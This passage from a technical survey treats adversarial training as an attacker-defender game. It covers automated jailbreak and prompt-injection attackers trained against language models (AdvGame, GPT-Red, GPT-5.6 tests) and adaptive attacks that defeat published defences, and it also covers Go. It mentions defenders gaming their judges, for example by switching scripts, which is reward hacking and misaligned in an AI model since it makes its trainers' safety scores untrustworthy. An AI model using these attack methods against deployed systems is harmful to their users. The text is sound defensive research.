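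The zero-sum safety theorem does not cover this game. Paulus and colleagues derived a unique equilibrium for an idealized version that penalizes moving away from the starting models. However, the defender in that equilibrium has access to the original seed, while the real defender receives only the rewritten prompt.

They tested several versions on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. HarmBench here is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that earlier attacks had produced against other models. The figures are attack success rates:

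| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, frozen attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no model averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame, trained with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

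The DAN column casts some doubt on whether the gains from Self-RedTeam generalize. For the same 7B model, Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%, Paulus and colleagues found no change, and Wen and colleagues, using Qwen3Guard as the judge, found only a small fall, from 32.7% to 32.3%. Both later groups confirmed clear gains on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, though.

AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam comes partly from greater resources. Its runs took up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type, and its judge had 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The change of game may also explain less of the lead than the change of training method. One version of AdvGame keeps the separate models and swapped goals but trains with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several texts for the same input and reinforces those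 that score above the group's average. Like Self-RedTeam, this version scores each reply on its own. It beat Self-RedTeam by less than two points on HarmBench but by almost 19 on WildJailbreak.

PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% against the original model to 37.2% with Self-RedTeam and 7.2% with AdvGame. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find unreadable strings of text, still succeeded 23.4% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against AdvGame. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, so its defender is not trained against such strings.

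AdvGame training also made the models refuse more harmless prompts, especially Llama 3.1 8B. That model answered 69.9% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, down from 98.8% before training. Qwen still answered 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the difference to the Llama attacker, which they think produced too narrow a range of these prompts.

### How much an adapting attacker adds

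Freezing AdvGame's attacker hurt results much less than changing the judge or dropping the averaging. The frozen attacker had learned the required format but had not been trained to get past the defender. On HarmBench, a defender trained against it was almost as robust as one trained against an improving attacker, though attack success on WildJailbreak roughly doubled.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, freezing the attacker lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 19.8% to 12.7%. But the defender then answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in another test, compared with 94.5% after full training. The main benefit of continuing to train the attacker in these experiments was that the defender refused fewer harmless requests. The frozen attacker was already strong because Wen and colleagues had first trained it on examples of 20 rewriting strategies.

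The attacker's strength also mattered in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026). They trained the attacker before the defender's training began, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time against a 7B defender trained against a 7B attacker, and 21.2% of the time when the training attacker was a 14B model. However, the defender trained against the larger attacker also answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, 88.8% compared with 95.6%.

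Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable, but Bullwinkel and colleagues used it successfully, with separate scores for several goals. They scored the attacker on the harm in the defender's reply and the quality of its own prompt, and the defender on its safety on harmful requests and its helpfulness on harmless ones. They put the scores on a common scale before combining them, so that a score that varied little still counted.

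They also added fixed rules to close loopholes in the judging. One rule gave the defender no reward for switching to a non-Latin script when the request was in English. Paulus and colleagues saw similar signs of exploitation when they judged one reply at a time or used a smaller judge. Both changes produced higher rewards during training, but the defender trained by judging one reply at a time then did clearly worse on the benchmarks.

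### Why attacks become repetitive

An attacker that trains against a fixed defender can keep using the first weakness it finds. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics and found that such an attacker used a single tactic 86.3% of the time. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, because the defender learned to resist each successful attack, which removed the reward for repeating it.

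Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request, even though the defender was training alongside it. Two techniques for varying the attacker's word choice did not solve the problem, since different words can express the same strategy. They suspect that training against so few strategies left the defender weak on DAN, where attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

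OpenAI met the same problem on a much larger scale when it trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) reports that in early experiments with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. The researchers then used a population of defenders, each robust to different attacks. No single attack works well against all of them, so the attacker has to probe each defender for its own weakness. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

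### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

GPT-Red mainly practises prompt injection, in which hostile text in material that a model reads redirects its actions. Such text might sit in a web page or an email that an AI agent opens while doing a task. The attacker may edit one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unprotected files. This gives the game something closer to a perturbation set, although it limits where the attacker can write more than what it can write. Each round runs as follows:

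1. The training system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, sees the results and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn no reward.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker scores if it achieves its goal, and the defender scores if it resists and still completes the task.
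5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to finish its task, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. The game is usually not strictly zero-sum, because the attacker's and defender's rewards are not exact opposites.

An attacker and defender that take turns can cycle, as Balcan and colleagues showed for linear classifiers. Cycling here would have made later attackers lose their advantage against earlier defenders. In a smaller test run, Wallace and colleagues found that later attackers were almost uniformly better against every saved version of the defender. Defenders also became more robust when they trained with a learning attacker than with a frozen one. This benefit was clearer than in the AdvGame and MAGIC experiments.

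OpenAI used about as much computation to train GPT-Red as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. It then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, a production model. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from the attacks of an already trained attacker, while other models served as the defenders during GPT-Red's training.

To test GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues held back the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, several datasets, and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. In a separate exercise based on scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red could query the model while preparing each attack, and less than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This is an average over attempts, so an attacker who tries repeatedly could have a higher chance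 of success. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance, at least one in a series of ten would succeed about a third of the time.

The exercise used new scenarios, but the attacker was still GPT-Red, whose output had helped train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

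## Where the guarantees fail

A low worst-case loss protects a deployed model only under three conditions. The loss must reflect the errors the defender cares about, the search for attacks must find ones close to the worst case, and training must cover the attacks used against the model after deployment.

### When the loss misses the error

Users of a classifier care about how often it is wrong. But the error on any one input is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. The attacker and defender therefore both optimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function such as cross-entropy that stands in for the error rate.

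Replacing the error rate with cross-entropy is sound for the defender, because lowering cross-entropy also lowers an upper bound on the error rate. But Robey and colleagues showed by example that an attacker can raise this bound without causing any errors.

Suppose a model sorts images into ten classes and an attacker can change an image in one of two ways. After the first change, the model assigns a probability of 0.11 to the correct class, 0.09 to one wrong class and 0.10 to each of the other eight. After the second, it assigns 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to a wrong one.

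| | Correct class | Best wrong class | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | right |
| Second change | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy will pick a change that leaves the image correctly classified over one that causes an error if the first has a higher loss. The defender then trains on an image that it already classifies correctly. This mismatch between loss and error grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a nearly even spread of probability has a loss of about 6.9 even when the answer is right, while a narrow error between two classes has a loss of about 0.7.

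The surrogate still guarantees robustness wherever the worst-case loss is provably below 0.69, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that it "voids all guarantees" on robustness. Their objection does apply to the other inputs. On CIFAR-10, these include at least a quarter of the test images even for the best models, since attacks succeed on that many.

Their remedy is to have the attacker maximize the lead of a wrong class over the correct one. In the example, this lead is −0.01 after the first change and 0.02 after the second, so the attacker now picks the second. (Robey and colleagues compute the lead from the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities, but the sign is always the same.) A positive lead means an error, so the change with the largest lead causes an error if any allowed change does. Gradient methods can still pursue this goal. The attacker searches separately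 for each wrong class (nine for CIFAR-10) and keeps the change that gives the largest lead.

If the attacker maximizes a loss other than cross-entropy while the defender minimizes cross-entropy on the attacked input, the game is no longer zero-sum. Danskin's theorem also no longer justifies the defender's update, because it requires the attack to maximize the same loss that the defender minimizes.

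Robey and colleagues also blame the mismatch for robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls. When they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against a 10-step PGD attack, accuracy under PGD fell from a peak of 46.7% to 39.9% by the end of training. When they trained against 10 steps of their own attack instead, it fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%.

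The practical benefit is smaller than it appears from these figures. Under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell only from 44.4% to 42.6%. The best versions of the two networks were almost equally robust to this attack, so a developer who keeps the best version instead of the last would gain little robustness from the new method. Clean accuracy did differ, however, at 85.4% compared with 83.7%. The experiments also cover only one architecture and one dataset, so they are weak evidence for a general explanation of robust overfitting.

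The new attack nearly matched AutoAttack when used to test trained models. Robey and colleagues ran it on nine leading models from RobustBench, using 30 steps from a single start, and its estimates of robust accuracy were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than those of AutoAttack, which used 100 steps and five restarts. But one of AutoAttack's components, which also targets specific wrong classes, did at least as well with the same 30 steps. Standard evaluations therefore already avoid most of the problem in the ten-class example, and the mismatch matters mainly in training.

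### When the search falls short

Even with the right payoff, the players have to find good moves, and on a function with many peaks and valleys they usually settle for a local solution. In ordinary minimization this is a stationary point, where following the slope brings no worthwhile improvement, and gradient descent finds one efficiently. The min-max counterpart is a pair of choices at which, judging by the slope alone, neither player could gain more than a small tolerance by moving. This requirement is weak because many pairs that are not saddle points meet it, as does every local saddle point.

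Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that finding even an approximate stationary point can take exponentially many queries. They studied smooth functions with d variables per player, where neither player's choice restricts the other's options. An algorithm can query the function's value and gradient at any point. For some functions, every algorithm needs exponentially many queries in d, even if the tolerance shrinks only polynomially as d grows. This bound holds even with unlimited computation between queries. The proof constructs functions whose stationary points encode fixed points of a continuous map. Finding such fixed points is an older problem with its own exponential lower bound.

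Difficulties arise even when each player controls only one variable. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to find approximate fixed points of gradient descent-ascent, which are pairs of choices that barely move when the defender takes a step downhill and the attacker takes a step uphill. They proved that, for a tolerance τ, any deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/√τ in the worst case. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller therefore raises this minimum tenfold. This rules out the much slower growth they had asked about, in which a deterministic algorithm's work would be polynomial in the number of digits of precision.

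They also proved that the problem is CLS-hard when the algorithm can read the program that computes the function. CLS (continuous local search) is a class of problems that always have a solution and can be searched in steps that each improve on the last, but nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. A fast algorithm for the two-variable game would solve every problem in the class quickly.

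These worst-case results have limited bearing on real networks. The hard functions are artificial, and neither proof shows that the loss of an image classifier resembles them. The exponential bound also applies only to algorithms that can do no more than query the function, while a developer can inspect a network's weights. Bernasconi and Castiglioni had earlier proved a hardness result for algorithms that can inspect the function, but it depends on an unproven assumption about complexity classes.

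A stationary point is also not enough for the guarantee, because a much stronger attack may exist far from it. Bernasconi and colleagues mention a more relevant limit as background, the older result that no efficient method can come close to the global optimum of every smooth function. PGD is therefore not guaranteed in general to find a nearly worst-case attack, even on a single image.

Under much stricter assumptions, gradient methods do find an equilibrium. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, studied two players who each train a neural network. They proved that the players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability, which is a much stronger result than reaching a stationary point. The theorem has four main conditions:

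- Each network has two layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.
- The loss is convex in the minimizing network's outputs and concave in the other's, though it need not be so in the parameters. The two outputs may interact only in a simple, bilinear way.
- Both networks start from suitable random weights, and the players take small gradient steps in turn.
- The networks are extremely wide. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of input values.

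If the networks are wide enough, the players can reach equilibrium without moving far from their starting weights, so the game keeps its hidden convex-concave structure throughout training. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, the width condition requires about 40 billion hidden units per network, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Standard adversarial training does not fit the theorem. Its attacker has no network and picks a separate change for every image, and the changed image then passes through the defender's network. A second theorem by Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis is closer to an attack search, because its players choose inputs to fixed networks. But those networks have random weights, while an attacker normally faces a trained model. The first theorem is compatible with the hardness results because it covers only a narrow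 class of games, while they cover worst-case smooth functions.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The board game Go is zero-sum, and its payoff needs no surrogate because the rules determine exactly who has won. An attacker can make only legal moves. Robustness need not reduce playing strength, because a perfect player would be both strong and robust. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for these reasons in their paper *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

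The main defender was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of search steps per move, called visits, largely determines how well it plays. A version from late 2023 is superhuman at 64 visits.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker on games against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it loses to amateurs. Its strategy relies on KataGo misjudging the safety of large ring-shaped groups of stones, so Tseng and colleagues call it a cyclic attack.

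KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions based on the attack. The new versions beat the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, and another that won 91% at 512 visits with an unrelated trick. The developer added positions from both, and by May 2024 the two attackers' win rates had dropped to 3% and 0%. Another cyclic attacker then beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

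Tseng and colleagues also tested a more thorough defence, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original attacker. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the defender until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving. Games against the attacker made up 18% of its training, and the rest were games against itself, which preserved its general skill. They then trained the attacker against the new defender until it won most games or used up its computing budget.

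In each round, the defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and the final defender also beat all the earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker, trained against this final defender, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker outside the series, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. The new attacker had no access to the intermediate defenders, but it still found a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

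| Defender | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New, outside the series | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| After nine rounds | New, outside the series | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |

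The defence was a partial success, because attacks became harder when the defender searched more. The new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender's search increased from 512 to 4,096 visits, and further training did not help it at the higher setting. The original attacker, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at high visit counts. The defended program was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to its undefended ancestor when both used 4,096 visits.

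### Why the Go defences did not generalize

Later defenders still beat earlier attackers, because their training data included games from every previous round, and later attackers could generally beat earlier defenders. The players therefore did not simply cycle, as they can in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues. But the defenders struggled against variations of the attack they had not trained on. All nine attackers in the series exploited ring-shaped groups, but they varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor, and an amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo's network learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea.

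Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play is partly responsible. A program that plays only against itself rarely sees strategies it would not choose, so a wrong rule for judging groups can persist. Training against too few attacks may be another cause. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, which limited the number of rounds. Since defending against any fixed attack took little computation, they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

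Another possible cause of the weakness was KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A retrained version of the original attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, so convolution alone does not explain the weakness.

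A hybrid of the two designs has done better against the original attacker. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, then tested each in 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded 70.4% of the time against the purely convolutional network and 23.9% of the time against the hybrid. They left other attack strategies to future work. KataGo's updated versions had also resisted the original attacker but lost to attackers trained against them.

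Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a population of opponents, which might expose a program to more strategies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this idea in a different two-player game. Two population methods, league training and PSRO (policy-space response oracles), generally produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. But a newly trained opponent still learned to beat the players from every method more than half the time, so no player was close to a Nash equilibrium.

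### When the attacker adapts to a language model

Published defences for language models have shown the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each, and got past all 12. Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most, although most of the defences were originally reported to have rates near zero.

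Training on the new attacks may only lead to another round of attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, repeatedly adjusts its attacks to the defence being tested. If a developer trained a detector of hostile text on these attacks, the benchmark would then adjust its attacks to the new detector. CaMeL and ROPE, the most robust defences in its tests, restrict where an AI agent may get the information it passes to its tools, such as the recipient of an email, rather than trying to recognize hostile text. This restriction applies however the attacker words the text, so it does not depend on training against similar attacks.
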